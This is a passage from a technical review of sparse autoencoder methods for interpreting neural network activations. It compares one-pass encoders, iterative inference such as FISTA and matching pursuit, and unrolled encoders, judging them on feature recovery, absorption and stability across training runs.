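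The sorting uses a quantity called angular variance. For latent j, take all the activations on which it fires, scale each to unit length and average them. If μ_j is the average, then

AVar_j = 1 − ‖μ_j‖

When the activations all point the same way, their average has length 1 and the variance is zero. When they point in many directions, the average is short and the variance approaches 1. A high variance is supposed to identify polysemantic latents.

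It can also pick out a latent that responds to exactly one concept, if that concept occurs alongside many different features. Suppose a feature always has strength 1 and occurs each time with a different feature of strength 2, and all these features are at right angles to each other. The first feature's direction then contributes 0.45 to every scaled activation, while the other features' contributions average out over many examples. The variance is 0.55, although the latent detects a single feature perfectly. A latent for commas, which occur in every kind of text, might look polysemantic for this reason.

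The summary of *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* describes a setup with eight groups, limited to 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 active latents, or 26 in total. The group encoders start with the original encoder's weights and then train further under these limits. On Pythia, LocA-SAE had no dead latents and the lowest splitting and absorption, but its reconstruction error of 0.427 was about five times that of ISTA refinement.

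LocA-SAE probably doesn't make inference any less amortized. An ordinary linear encoder already has a separate row for each latent, so dividing the rows among eight matrices gives exactly the same scores before training continues, and no latent gains a more flexible rule. If each group's encoder is a linear map followed by TopK, as in the summary, the only change to the encoder's form is that each group has its own quota of active latents. Quotas could well reduce dead latents, because latents would compete only within their group, and feature splitting could fall if similar latents share a group. One could test this by giving an ordinary TopK SAE the same extra training, with and without the quotas.

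### Tests with known features

Nobody can check whether a new code for a language model's activations contains the right features, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced encoders on artificial data. Each feature had a random direction, and each activation was a sum of features, usually 10, with strengths between 0 and 1. The total number of features ranged from 50 to 10,000. They also withheld certain combinations of features from training. One chosen feature appeared only with features from the first half of the list in the training set, and only with features from the second half in the test set.

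They coded the test activations in three ways with each SAE's dictionary: with the SAE's own encoder, with FISTA starting from a code of zeros (a cold start), and with FISTA starting from the encoder's code (a warm start). For comparison, they learned another dictionary by alternating between FISTA and updates to the atoms, and they also ran FISTA with the true dictionary. They measured the MCC between the values of the latents and those of the true features.

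| Dictionary | Inference | Approximate MCC |
|---|---|---|
| from the SAE | the SAE's encoder | 0.15–0.4 |
| from the SAE | FISTA, cold or warm start | 0.15–0.4 |
| learned with FISTA | FISTA | 0.75–0.95 |
| true atoms | FISTA | 0.95 or higher |

The last row shows that the problem can be solved, and the second row shows that better inference does not solve it with the SAE's atoms. After 100 steps, FISTA gave the same result from a cold start as from a warm start at the encoder's code, as expected for an objective whose local minima are all global. The warm start helped only when FISTA ran for very few steps, and then mainly for TopK.

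The low scores come from the dictionaries themselves. With 100 features, the dictionary learned with FISTA had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true atoms, while most SAE dictionaries leveled off at a lower similarity. The learned atoms had the right lengths, and rescaling them changed nothing, so the errors were in their directions. With 5,000 features, neither method found the right directions, and similarities were only about 0.2 to 0.35.

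Most of the latents the encoders activated were also wrong. With 5,000 features, 10 of them active, the ReLU encoder activated about 120 latents and the JumpReLU encoder about 300, of which fewer than 1% were correct. The TopK encoder activated about 10, of which 3% were correct. Keeping the same active latents and refitting their values by least squares made the MCC worse. Google DeepMind's version of this control had also done worse than gradient pursuit, though it was evaluated on the language model's loss.

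With 100 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU encoders activated about 90% of their latents when only 10% of the features were present. SAEs that dense are hardly doing sparse coding, and there was little reason to expect their atoms to match single features. They are therefore weak evidence against the dictionaries of well-tuned SAEs, which researchers compare at a chosen L0.

FISTA's penalty was also 0.1, a thousand times the one used in SAE training, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 2. With 5,000 features and the best penalty, FISTA raised the MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs. The true dictionary allowed about 0.95, so better inference closed roughly a fifth of the gap. This supports their conclusion that the dictionary was the main limit, but not their stronger claim that replacing the encoder does not help.

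### The TopK exception

The result for TopK was different in the small problems. With 100 features, the TopK dictionary had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true atoms, and 90% of its atoms were close to correct. Yet only about half of the latents its encoder activated were correct. Under Barin-Pacela and colleagues' rule for diagnosing a failure, accurate atoms with inaccurate codes indicate that the encoder is at fault.

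The scores are consistent with this. FISTA with the TopK dictionary appears to have reached an MCC of 0.87 on the withheld combinations. In another experiment with 100 features, the TopK SAE's own codes leveled off at roughly 0.35 to 0.45, regardless of the amount of training data. The experiments differ in more than the inference method, and the second figure is for familiar combinations, which should be easier. Still, the difference suggests that better inference can roughly double the score when the atoms are good.

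It is unclear whether this holds for larger dictionaries. According to the paper's text, TopK's advantage disappears at scale, but according to one figure caption, its cosine similarity stays above 0.9 throughout. With 5,000 features, a large gap remained between the frozen dictionaries and the true one, which fits the text better.

The encoder was also at fault in a smaller experiment with three features in two dimensions, where training included only two of the three possible pairs. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder, which then recovered the features of the training pairs almost perfectly. When given the third pair, however, it mapped every activation onto the features of one of the training pairs. The atoms used for the training pairs could also have represented the new one, so the encoder had failed to generalize. Sparse coding recovered all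 three pairs.

### Two accounts of the same study

In their abstract in the 2026 conference proceedings, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failure on new combinations to amortization, which they describe as a larger source of error than any other. They also report that better inference at test time substantially improved performance, even with a dictionary from an SAE. Their current text reaches the opposite conclusion, that the dictionary is the bottleneck. A corrigendum to that text doesn't explain the difference, because it covers only the presentation of a table and states that the original claims stand.

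The results in the current text partly support both accounts. In the main comparison, replacing the encoder made no meaningful difference. In an appendix that varies the number of features, it consistently improved on the SAE's own codes, most of all on withheld combinations. For ReLU and JumpReLU, though, the improvement is small compared with that from a better dictionary.

### Encoder or dictionary?

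Google DeepMind found a clear benefit from replacing the encoder and Barin-Pacela and colleagues found little, partly because they measured different things. A code can reconstruct an activation better without identifying its features. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the learned atoms are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). When only the first feature is active, an encoder that uses only the first atom misses half of the activation's squared length. A better encoder also uses the second atom, which makes the reconstruction perfect, but the first latent still responds equally to both features. The later layers of a language model would receive a more accurate input, but a person reading the code would learn little more about the features.

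The artificial and real dictionaries were also trained very differently. Most of the artificial experiments used 5,000 samples. With 10 of 5,000 features active at a time, each feature occurs in only about 10 samples on average, which may be too few for any method to learn its direction. With 100 features in total, each occurs in about 500. Only the experiments on the smaller problem increased the number of samples, up to 100,000. There the dictionary learned with FISTA reached an MCC of 0.98 after 1,000 samples, but the SAEs did not catch up. Lack of data therefore doesn't explain why the SAEs failed on small problems, though it might explain why every method failed on large ones.

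Inference-time optimization cannot repair atoms that the original encoder helped to spoil, but updating the atoms with better codes can. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also used SAE dictionaries as the starting point for further dictionary learning with FISTA. With 100 features, the TopK dictionary began at an MCC of 0.87 and reached 0.94 within five rounds of updates, while a random dictionary began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to get there. Starting from ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries saved about 20 to 50 rounds compared with a random start, and all the SAE dictionaries reached the same final score as the random one.

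This suggests that a poor dictionary can be what directly limits the results, even when the encoder is partly responsible for the dictionary being poor. Careful inference is still not enough to ensure a good dictionary. With 10,000 features, the dictionary learned with FISTA reached an MCC of only about 0.3, although FISTA with the true atoms still scored at least 0.95.

Learning with FISTA does work on real activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16,384 atoms on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and used its codes for eight text classification tasks. Average accuracy was 95.79%, compared with 94.63% for a TopK SAE and 95.62% for a classifier on the raw activations. The FISTA codes beat the SAE on all eight tasks, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. On Pythia-70M, the lead over both alternatives was only 0.17 points. These comparisons change the dictionary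 and the inference method together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The classifiers could also combine latents, and none of the tasks tested new combinations of concepts.

None of these studies includes the comparison that would separate the two causes on a language model. That comparison would require two dictionaries, one learned with a one-pass encoder and the other with iterative inference, and the same activations coded with both methods on each dictionary. The second dictionary would need a one-pass encoder trained for it after its atoms were fixed.

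## Do matching pursuit encoders find better features?

A matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) learns its dictionary with iterative inference from the start, so its atoms can adapt to how the encoder picks them. At the same L0, it reconstructs activations better than one-pass SAEs. Its features matched the true ones best on a small artificial hierarchy, but they did worse than those of the leading one-pass SAEs on a language model and a much larger artificial dataset.

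### Training and stopping

An MP-SAE runs matching pursuit with the decoder's own atoms, so it has about half as many weights as an ordinary SAE with the same number of latents. The training loss is the squared length of the residual after the last step. The loss has no sparsity penalty because each step can activate at most one new latent.

The simplest stopping rule is to run a fixed number of steps on every input. Another is to stop once the residual is shorter than a chosen length, so simple inputs use fewer latents than complex ones. Some residuals may never get that short, so this rule needs a safeguard, such as also stopping when the encoder begins to repeat its picks or reaches a maximum number of steps.

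### Conditional orthogonality

The motive for the design is a pattern that Park and co-workers found in language models. Directions for concepts at different levels of a hierarchy, such as "animal" and "dog", tend to be perpendicular, while directions for concepts at the same level, such as "dog" and "cat", can overlap. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, call this conditional orthogonality:

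dᵢ·dⱼ = 0 whenever concepts i and j are at different levels

Suppose the atoms are (1, 0, 0) for "animal", (0, 1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for "cat". An activation with "dog" at strength 1 and "animal" at strength 0.5 is (0.5, 1, 0). The scores of the three atoms are 0.5, 1 and 0.6, so a TopK encoder that uses the atoms as rows and keeps two latents would choose "dog" and "cat". Matching pursuit picks "dog" first, which leaves (0.5, 0, 0), and then picks "animal", so it recovers both features at their exact strengths.

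The algorithm doesn't distinguish between levels, though, so once the encoder has subtracted an atom, any atom close to it scores low at the next step, even one from a different level. This helps when overlapping concepts rarely occur together, like "dog" and "cat", but it could hurt when both are present. The residual is guaranteed to be perpendicular only to the last atom chosen, but in practice it was often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

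*From Flat to Hierarchical* also makes the broader claim that an MP-SAE can find features that no single linear map can read from an activation. Each score is linear in the residual, but the residual is a nonlinear function of the input because the atoms already subtracted depend on the input. This shows what the encoder can compute, but not that networks contain such features. The evidence that they do is indirect, mainly better reconstruction.

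### Digits, images and captions

Costa and colleagues trained MP-SAEs directly on images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With ten active latents, the MP-SAE kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the one-pass SAEs leveled off. In a dictionary of 1,000 atoms, the ones the MP-SAE used most often looked like pen strokes, and the ones with the highest average values looked like whole digits. The encoder tended to pick the digit-like atoms first, then refine the image with strokes.

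They see this as a hint of hierarchy. The algorithm explains part of the pattern, because it always takes the largest available score and so tends to give early picks larger values. The resemblance of the early atoms to digits is a real finding, although it was judged by eye.

The atoms in an MP-SAE dictionary also overlap more than those in one-pass dictionaries. Costa and colleagues measured this with the Babel function, the largest total overlap between one atom and r others:

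μ(r) = max over j and S of Σ |dᵢ·dⱼ|, summed over the r atoms i in S

μ(r) is the largest sum of absolute inner products between one atom and r others. For the atoms (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), μ(2) is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The MP-SAE had the highest μ for its whole dictionary, but a low μ for the atoms it used together on the same input. An MP-SAE can therefore contain similar atoms but use only one of them at a time.

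Similar results held for four vision networks (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT). The researchers trained SAEs on final-layer activations for the ImageNet training images, with 25 times as many latents as dimensions. For DINOv2, training used about 17 billion activation vectors in total over 50 passes through the data. At the same sparsity, MP-SAEs had a higher R² than ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on every network. Each point on the curves of R² against sparsity comes from a single trained SAE.

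Because an extra step can't raise the error, an MP-SAE lets the researcher choose the number of active latents after training. On DINOv2, the error kept falling as the number of steps rose, whereas ReLU SAEs leveled off and TopK SAEs could get worse when they used more latents than in training. The same held for a small language model trained on children's stories, with one qualification. Early in training, the MP-SAE's error leveled off as steps were added, and only later in training did it keep falling beyond the number of steps the MP-SAE was trained with. Being able to choose the number of latents afterward is useful when nobody knows the right L0, but a falling error doesn't show that the extra latents mean anything.

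The most interesting claim concerns networks that place images and captions in a shared space. The researchers trained SAEs with five active latents on about 100,000 images and 500,000 captions, and computed a score for each latent:

modality score = mean value on images / (mean value on images + mean value on captions)

Most latents in the one-pass SAEs scored near 0 or 1, so each responded almost entirely to either captions or images. MP-SAEs had many more latents near 0.5, which responded to both. The researchers suggest that the early steps capture what is specific to images or to text and leave shared meaning in the residual.

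But a score of 0.5 is weak evidence of a shared concept. A latent for "zebra" would score 0.5 by firing on pictures of zebras and on captions that mention them, but a latent that fills in small leftover errors on unrelated images and captions would too. Checking whether a latent fires on both an image and that image's own caption would distinguish the two.

### A small hierarchy

The strongest evidence that matching pursuit encoders find better features comes from experiments on artificial data in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. The data contain 20 concepts in 20 dimensions, arranged in a tree with 11 parents, three of which have three children each. A child can be active only when its parent is, and only one child of a parent can be active at a time. On average, 1.36 concepts are active per input. The paper varies the overlap between siblings and trains each autoencoder design ten times.

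ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed feature absorption, with the children's atoms pointing partly along their parent's direction. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided this, but they gave siblings negative overlaps that the true concepts didn't have. The MP-SAE recovered the dictionary and the codes perfectly when siblings had a cosine similarity of 0 or 0.3, and partially recovered the structure at 0.6. At 0.9, every design did worse, and the MP-SAE kept parents and children separate but captured the similarity between siblings less accurately.

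Weight tying could also explain this success, because the MP-SAE shared its weights between encoder and decoder and the other SAEs did not. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that tying the weights is enough to remove absorption in toy models, even with a one-pass encoder. The MP-SAE comparison included no tied one-pass SAE, so it can't separate the effect of tying from that of matching pursuit.

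The other difference is sparsity. The one-pass SAEs had to reach an L0 of 1.36, whereas the MP-SAE ran until the residual's norm was below 0.05 or its set of active latents stopped changing. Absorption reduces the number of active latents, but the MP-SAE was under little pressure to keep that number low. The data also had no more concepts than dimensions, so the experiment didn't test superposition.

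### Gemma-2-2B

In December 2025, Chanin trained MP-SAEs with 32,000 latents on 300 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model large enough for the standard benchmarks. Chanin adjusted the stopping rule so that one MP-SAE had an L0 of about 85 and another about 265, then trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on the same data with matching L0. A third MP-SAE ran exactly 85 steps on every token.

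The MP-SAEs explained the most variance at both levels of L0, and the Matryoshka SAEs explained the least. On sparse probing, however, every MP-SAE scored clearly below the one-pass SAEs, whether the classifier could use one latent or 16. The probing tasks came from sae-probes, one of the least noisy measures in Chanin's later audit, so noise in the scores probably doesn't explain the gap. Variation between training runs could still matter, because each setting had only one SAE.

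The absorption results were more surprising, since MP-SAEs are designed to handle hierarchy. They scored much worse than BatchTopK SAEs on SAEBench's absorption measure, and Matryoshka SAEs scored best. Chanin found no reason why the measure would be invalid for matching pursuit. A possible explanation to check is that a dictionary with more overlapping atoms has more latents that could absorb a feature.

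Training an MP-SAE took about 24 hours on an H100 processor, compared with about two hours for a conventional SAE. Without a limit on the number of steps or a threshold for the residual, it could easily have taken more than 100 hours. The version with exactly 85 steps trained more than three times as fast as the one with a variable number and reconstructed slightly better, so adapting the number of latents to each token brought no visible benefit here.

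Chanin did not consider the comparison rigorous, but still recommended trying BatchTopK, JumpReLU or Matryoshka SAEs first for interpretability work. Costa and colleagues describe MP-SAE as a tool for one kind of structure, not as a better general-purpose SAE, and warn that it may work poorly for flat or entangled concepts.

### Known features at scale

SynthSAEBench has known features, so it can show whether low probing scores reflect poor features or unsuitable labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained MP-SAEs with a fixed number of steps, at L0 from 15 to 45. MP-SAEs explained more variance than any other design, but scored poorly on both their atoms (MCC) and their latents (firing F1).

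The benchmark differs from the small hierarchy in several ways that could affect the result.

| | Small hierarchy | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| True features | 20 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 20 | 768 |
| Active features per input | 1.36 | 34 |
| Overlap between features | siblings only, up to 0.9 | slight, across all features |
| Stopping rule | short residual or stable set of latents | fixed number of steps |
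| Best match to the true features | MP-SAE | Matryoshka |

With a deeper hierarchy of up to six levels, MP-SAEs again reconstructed best but had less accurate features than BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. Depth alone therefore doesn't help matching pursuit find better features. But siblings in SynthSAEBench overlap no more than other features do, so it lacks the structure that Costa and colleagues had in mind. Neither dataset combines superposition with strongly overlapping siblings.

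Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied superposition by changing the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536 while holding L0 at 25. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features, which should make reconstruction harder. As overlap increased, variance explained fell for the other SAEs but rose for MP-SAEs, even though the MP-SAEs' MCC and firing F1 fell. They conclude that MP-SAEs use the accidental overlap between features to lower the error without learning the features themselves.

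Matching pursuit can lower the error considerably even with atoms that have nothing to do with the features present. Suppose the residual points in a random direction and the dictionary consists of 4,096 random atoms. The best match removes less than 1% of the residual's squared length in 1,536 dimensions and about 5% in 256 dimensions. Matching pursuit can repeat this reduction at every step. A one-pass encoder can't choose atoms to match the residual, because it scores every atom on the original activation.

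Some of what the MP-SAE fits may still be real features. The SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as there are features, so the residual contains features with no atom of their own. Representing these with unrelated atoms improves the reconstruction but makes the latents less accurate, which would cause the same loss of F1. Testing SAEs with as many latents as features would help show how much of the problem comes from the narrow dictionary.

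The benchmark also weakens the argument about nonlinear features. Linear classifiers could detect its most frequent features almost perfectly, yet MP-SAEs still reconstructed the activations best. Better reconstruction is therefore not a sign that an encoder has found features that linear encoders cannot find.

One clear advantage of MP-SAEs is that they had no dead latents in any setting of SynthSAEBench, even without an auxiliary loss. BatchTopK SAEs had some at an L0 of 15 and Matryoshka SAEs had more, although both used such a loss. Chanin's MP-SAEs on Gemma also had none, though much wider dictionaries might have some. But a live latent isn't informative if it fires only to reduce leftover error. Similarly, Vafaii and colleagues point out that the grouped encoders of Sun, Wang and Hu eliminated dead latents on Gemma but scored below a standard SAE on probing.

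### Does a more expressive encoder absorb more?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that overfitting may explain why simple linear encoders are hard to beat despite their known limits. Training rewards low error at a given sparsity, whether or not the atoms match real features, and a more flexible encoder has more ways to lower the error with atoms that don't match them.

The clearest example is absorption, which requires the encoder to switch off a general latent whenever a more specific one fires. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes absorption as an optimal strategy for lowering the L1 loss and increasing sparsity, and reports signs of it in TopK SAEs as well.

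In the earlier example, the token "short" has the activation (1, 1), and the absorbed dictionary has the atoms (1, 0) for "starts with S" and (0.71, 0.71) for "short". A ReLU encoder that uses these atoms as rows returns (1, 1.41), so it counts the S twice and reconstructs (2, 1). A separate encoder matrix avoids this with the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1.41), because the −1 turns off the "starts with S" latent on this token. The SAEs in *A is for Absorption* learned a negative component like this −1.

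Matching pursuit gets the same result with tied weights. The "short" atom has the higher score, 1.41, so the encoder picks it first. This leaves a residual of zero, so the "starts with S" latent stays off. For another word that begins with S, with activation (1, 0), the encoder picks the general atom and also needs only one step. With the correct atoms, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the token "short" needs two steps, and stopping after one would leave half of its squared length unexplained. Subtracting the chosen atom's contribution therefore keeps the "starts with S" latent off, as the negative weight does in an untied encoder. This could explain why tying prevented absorption in toy models but didn't prevent it in the MP-SAEs on Gemma.

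The main evidence against the argument that expressive inference encourages absorption comes from *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Sun, Wang and Hu refined each code with ISTA and found less absorption. However, the inference methods they compared share a fixed decoder, so ISTA could choose different atoms for an input but couldn't create atoms that merge two features. An MP-SAE learns its atoms during training, when merging features can still lower the loss.

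Both findings can be right. Better inference may undo absorption that the original encoder caused, but it may also make merged atoms more useful when the dictionary can change. The evidence from refinement is also mixed. Vafaii and colleagues note that extra ISTA steps hardly changed the probing scores of a BatchTopK SAE, and that solving for each code from scratch made feature splitting worse for a TopK SAE on Gemma.

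Running matching pursuit on a frozen BatchTopK dictionary would test this explanation. If absorption stayed low on the frozen dictionary but was high in an MP-SAE, the merged atoms would be the cause. If absorption rose on the frozen dictionary too, the cause would be the way matching pursuit selects atoms, even without any change to the atoms.

The cause may also be matching pursuit's greedy selection rather than its expressiveness. The MLP encoder of O'Neill and colleagues was also more expressive than a linear one, yet its latents had higher interpretability scores. Barin-Pacela and colleagues stress that matching pursuit isn't guaranteed to find the best code, and the earlier examples showed that its greedy picks favor an atom that partly matches several active features. The digit-like atoms on MNIST may be an example. Each combines many strokes, which looks like a useful coarse feature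 in an image but would count as absorption if researchers wanted a separate latent for every stroke. An SAE trained with ISTA would avoid greedy picks, but its L1 penalty would still favor the merged atom for "short", because the penalty is 1.41λ for that atom and 2λ for the two correct atoms.

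## Do unrolled encoders give stable and robust features?

A researcher who bases an explanation on a latent needs it to hold up under three kinds of change. Retraining the SAE from a different random initialization should give nearly the same dictionary and codes. Rewording a text without changing its meaning should leave mostly the same latents active. Changing the number of active latents after training should not ruin the code. An encoder can handle one of these changes well and another badly, so each needs its own test.

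The evidence on unrolled encoders is mostly about retraining and comes from Nelson and colleagues. They call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the atoms. Researchers can test for this on real activations because they don't need to know the model's true features. Identifiability is a minimum requirement, because two runs can agree and both be wrong.

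### Same dictionary, different codes

Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs can share a dictionary and still code an activation differently. Their proof uses two pairs of atoms in the same plane. Suppose one pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other is (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first pair, and also about 0.75 times the sum of the second. Both codes use two latents and reconstruct the activation exactly, so a TopK SAE's loss is the same for both.

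The proof uses an extreme dictionary whose atoms all lie in a k-dimensional subspace, where k is the number of active latents. It therefore shows that this flaw is possible, but not that trained dictionaries have it.

Nelson and colleagues measure how stable trained SAEs are by comparing their codes as well as their atoms. They train SAEs with the same settings but different random seeds, then pair the atoms of two dictionaries by cosine similarity. Code overlap is the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in either. If each code has 40 active latents and 27 of them match, the overlap is 27/53, or about 0.5.

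### The approximate restricted isometry condition

Codes are unique when the atoms that might be active together are distinct enough. The restricted isometry property expresses this as

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code z. With a small δ, any small set of atoms is nearly at right angles, so a code and its reconstruction have about the same length. Nobody can check this directly for a large dictionary, since 4,096 atoms form more than 10⁹⁶ different sets of 40.

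Nelson and colleagues relax the condition so that it covers only the combinations an SAE uses. For any two inputs, the approximate condition requires the inequality to hold for every code built from the latents active on either one. When δ is below 1, two different codes built from these latents cannot give the same reconstruction, because their difference would be a nonzero code with a reconstruction of zero, which the inequality rules out.

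For a set S of atoms with unit length, they measure the departure from right angles by

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)², summed over all i ≠ j in S

For the two atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), this is 0.36. The training loss includes 0.1 times an estimate of R. Comparing pairs of inputs would be too slow, so the estimate uses the 2k latents with the largest absolute scores for each input, which include the active latents and their closest competitors.

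They also prove that two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both satisfy the condition, reconstruct every activation closely enough, and use their atoms in sufficiently varied combinations. The mismatch shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. While formalizing the proof in Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra, they found that one assumption about how varied the combinations must be was too weak, and fixed the proof by strengthening it.

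The theorem needs a much smaller error than their SAEs achieve. With 40 active latents and activations of unit length, its bound requires the error vector to be less than 1% of the activation's length. Their best average squared error was 0.001 on artificial data and 0.148 on a language model, which correspond to error vectors of about 3% and 38% of the activation's length. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about these SAEs, though it does give a reason to want distinct atoms and low error.

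### A five-step encoder

Even with a good dictionary, the encoder has to find the right code. Nelson and colleagues call their design the identifiable SAE (iSAE), and the version with a multistep encoder iSAE-ME. Its encoder follows LISTA, but selects latents with AbsTopK, the signed version of TopK:

z₀ = 0

zₜ = AbsTopK(W(x − b) + Szₜ₋₁), for t = 1 to 5

After the first step, which is an ordinary one-pass encoder, the learned matrix S adjusts the scores according to which latents are already active. For example, take the earlier atoms (1, 0, 0) for "animal", (0, 1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for "cat". The activation (0.5, 1, 0) contains "animal" and "dog". With k = 2, b = 0, W = Dᵀ and S = I − DᵀD, the encoder corrects its first choice:

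| Step | Scores of "animal", "dog" and "cat" | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 1, 0.6 | (0, 1, 0.6) |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.64, 0 | (0.5, 0.64, 0) |
| 3 | 0.5, 1, 0.22 | (0.5, 1, 0) |
| 4 | 0.5, 1, 0 | (0.5, 1, 0) |

A trained encoder learns its own W and S, so it doesn't have to follow these exact steps. The results seemed to change little as the number of steps varied from 3 to 10.

Training iSAE-ME on 512 million activations from Pythia-160M took about five hours, compared with four for a TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues say the design scales extremely well, but they tested it only with 4,096 latents. At that size, S already has 17 million entries, while W has 3 million.

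### Results on artificial data

The experiments add one change at a time. AbsTopK allows negative latents, iSAE adds the penalty on overlapping atoms, and iSAE-ME adds the extra encoder steps. All designs use the same training recipe.

Each artificial activation has 768 dimensions and is a noiseless sum of 40 out of 4,096 features, whose directions are random. Nelson and colleagues also encoded these activations by running orthogonal matching pursuit on each learned dictionary, to see whether better inference would make the codes more stable.

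| Design | Squared error | Code overlap, own encoder | Code overlap, matching pursuit | Similarity of dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.606 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.935 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.913 | 0.933 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

The AbsTopK row separates the encoder's effect from the dictionary's. Matching pursuit on the AbsTopK dictionary's atoms gave an overlap of 0.914, compared with 0.487 for the SAE's own encoder. The atoms could support stable codes that the one-pass encoder missed but the five-step encoder found.

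Barin-Pacela and colleagues' results on artificial data suggested that the dictionary was the main limit, but they trained most of their SAEs on only 5,000 samples, compared with about 82 million here.

The penalty on overlapping atoms made no difference here, probably because the atoms already overlapped about as little as random directions do. Eighty random directions in 768 dimensions have an R of about 0.10, and all four designs were close to that.

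In a harder version, the true atoms form clusters. The code overlap was 0.873 for iSAE-ME and 0.497 for iSAE, although iSAE-ME's atoms were far more similar to one another (R of 0.230, compared with 0.095). An accurate dictionary has to contain similar atoms here because the true atoms are clustered. The gain must therefore have come from the encoder and a more accurate dictionary, not from more nearly orthogonal atoms.

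These data suit the winning designs. The features' strengths are positive or negative with equal probability, so a TopK SAE needs two atoms for each feature and has room for only half the features. The strengths of the 40 active features are also the largest in magnitude of 4,096 draws from a normal distribution. Nearly all of them exceed 2.5 in magnitude, and all other features have a strength of exactly zero, so an encoder never has to distinguish a weak feature from interference.

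### Results on language and vision models

On real activations, the five-step encoder reconstructed best but was less stable than the one-pass versions. The table shows the results for layer 12 of Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and k = 40. Code distance is the length of the difference between two runs' codes, divided by the average length of a code.

| Design | Squared error | Code overlap, own encoder | Code overlap, matching pursuit | Code distance | Similarity of dictionaries |
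|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.492 | 0.813 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.212 | 0.873 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.256 | 0.858 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.297 | 0.797 |

Two runs of iSAE-ME shared roughly 22 of 40 active latents, compared with 23 for TopK and 31 for AbsTopK. On DINOv2, iSAE-ME again had the lowest error (0.191, against 0.217 for TopK) and the lowest overlap (0.356, against 0.519 for TopK). iSAE was the most stable there, with an overlap of 0.585.

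iSAE-ME compares better with TopK on code distance. On Pythia, its codes differed less between runs than TopK's did, although slightly fewer of its latents matched. A distance of 0.297 means the unmatched latents hold at most about 4% of a code's squared length, so most of them must be weak. On DINOv2, iSAE-ME and TopK had nearly equal distances.

Matching pursuit gave less stable codes than the SAE's own encoder for every design on both models, the reverse of the result on artificial data. So more careful inference doesn't always make codes more reproducible. Matching pursuit is greedy, and it may amplify small differences between two dictionaries because each choice changes the residual that the next choice depends on.

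Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle for iSAE-ME is optimization. The encoder is expressive enough to reconstruct well, so they suspect that training converges to different solutions in different runs. They add that 4,096 latents may be too few for these activations.

Another possibility is that real activations have many almost equally good codes, and a more flexible encoder can reach more of them. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features if the best set of features is unique and training finds it. Either condition could fail here. Longer training might help with optimization, but it can't make the best set of features unique.

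The SAEBench results also show better reconstruction without clearly better features. When the reconstruction replaced the original activations, the language model's cross-entropy was 3.906 for iSAE-ME and 3.974 for TopK, so the extra steps preserved the model's predictions better. Sparse probing accuracy was between 0.906 and 0.909 for all four designs, which is too close to rank them.

On spurious correlation removal (SCR), iSAE-ME scored 0.293 and TopK 0.381. Nelson and colleagues suggest that this test favors TopK because it sets latents to zero, and zero clearly means "absent" only when latents can't be negative. But AbsTopK and iSAE also have signed latents, and they scored higher than iSAE-ME, at 0.330 and 0.348. On targeted probe perturbation (TPP), iSAE-ME and TopK scored about the same (0.044 and 0.043). Chanin's audit found both ablation tests unreliable, so these scores add little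 evidence.

### Which latents change between runs

Code overlap counts weak and strong latents equally, but the latents that differ between runs may matter less. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026), a large study of SAEs across seeds, models and layers, found that stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

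The unstable latents lay in low-dimensional subspaces that did recur between runs, so they were not pure noise. Different runs may find the same region of activation space but divide it along different axes, as in the example with two pairs of atoms in one plane.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that six simple statistics from a single run can predict which TopK SAE latents will reappear in other runs, and that crowding by neighboring latents is the best single predictor. The penalty in iSAE acts on a related quantity, the overlap among latents that compete on the same input.

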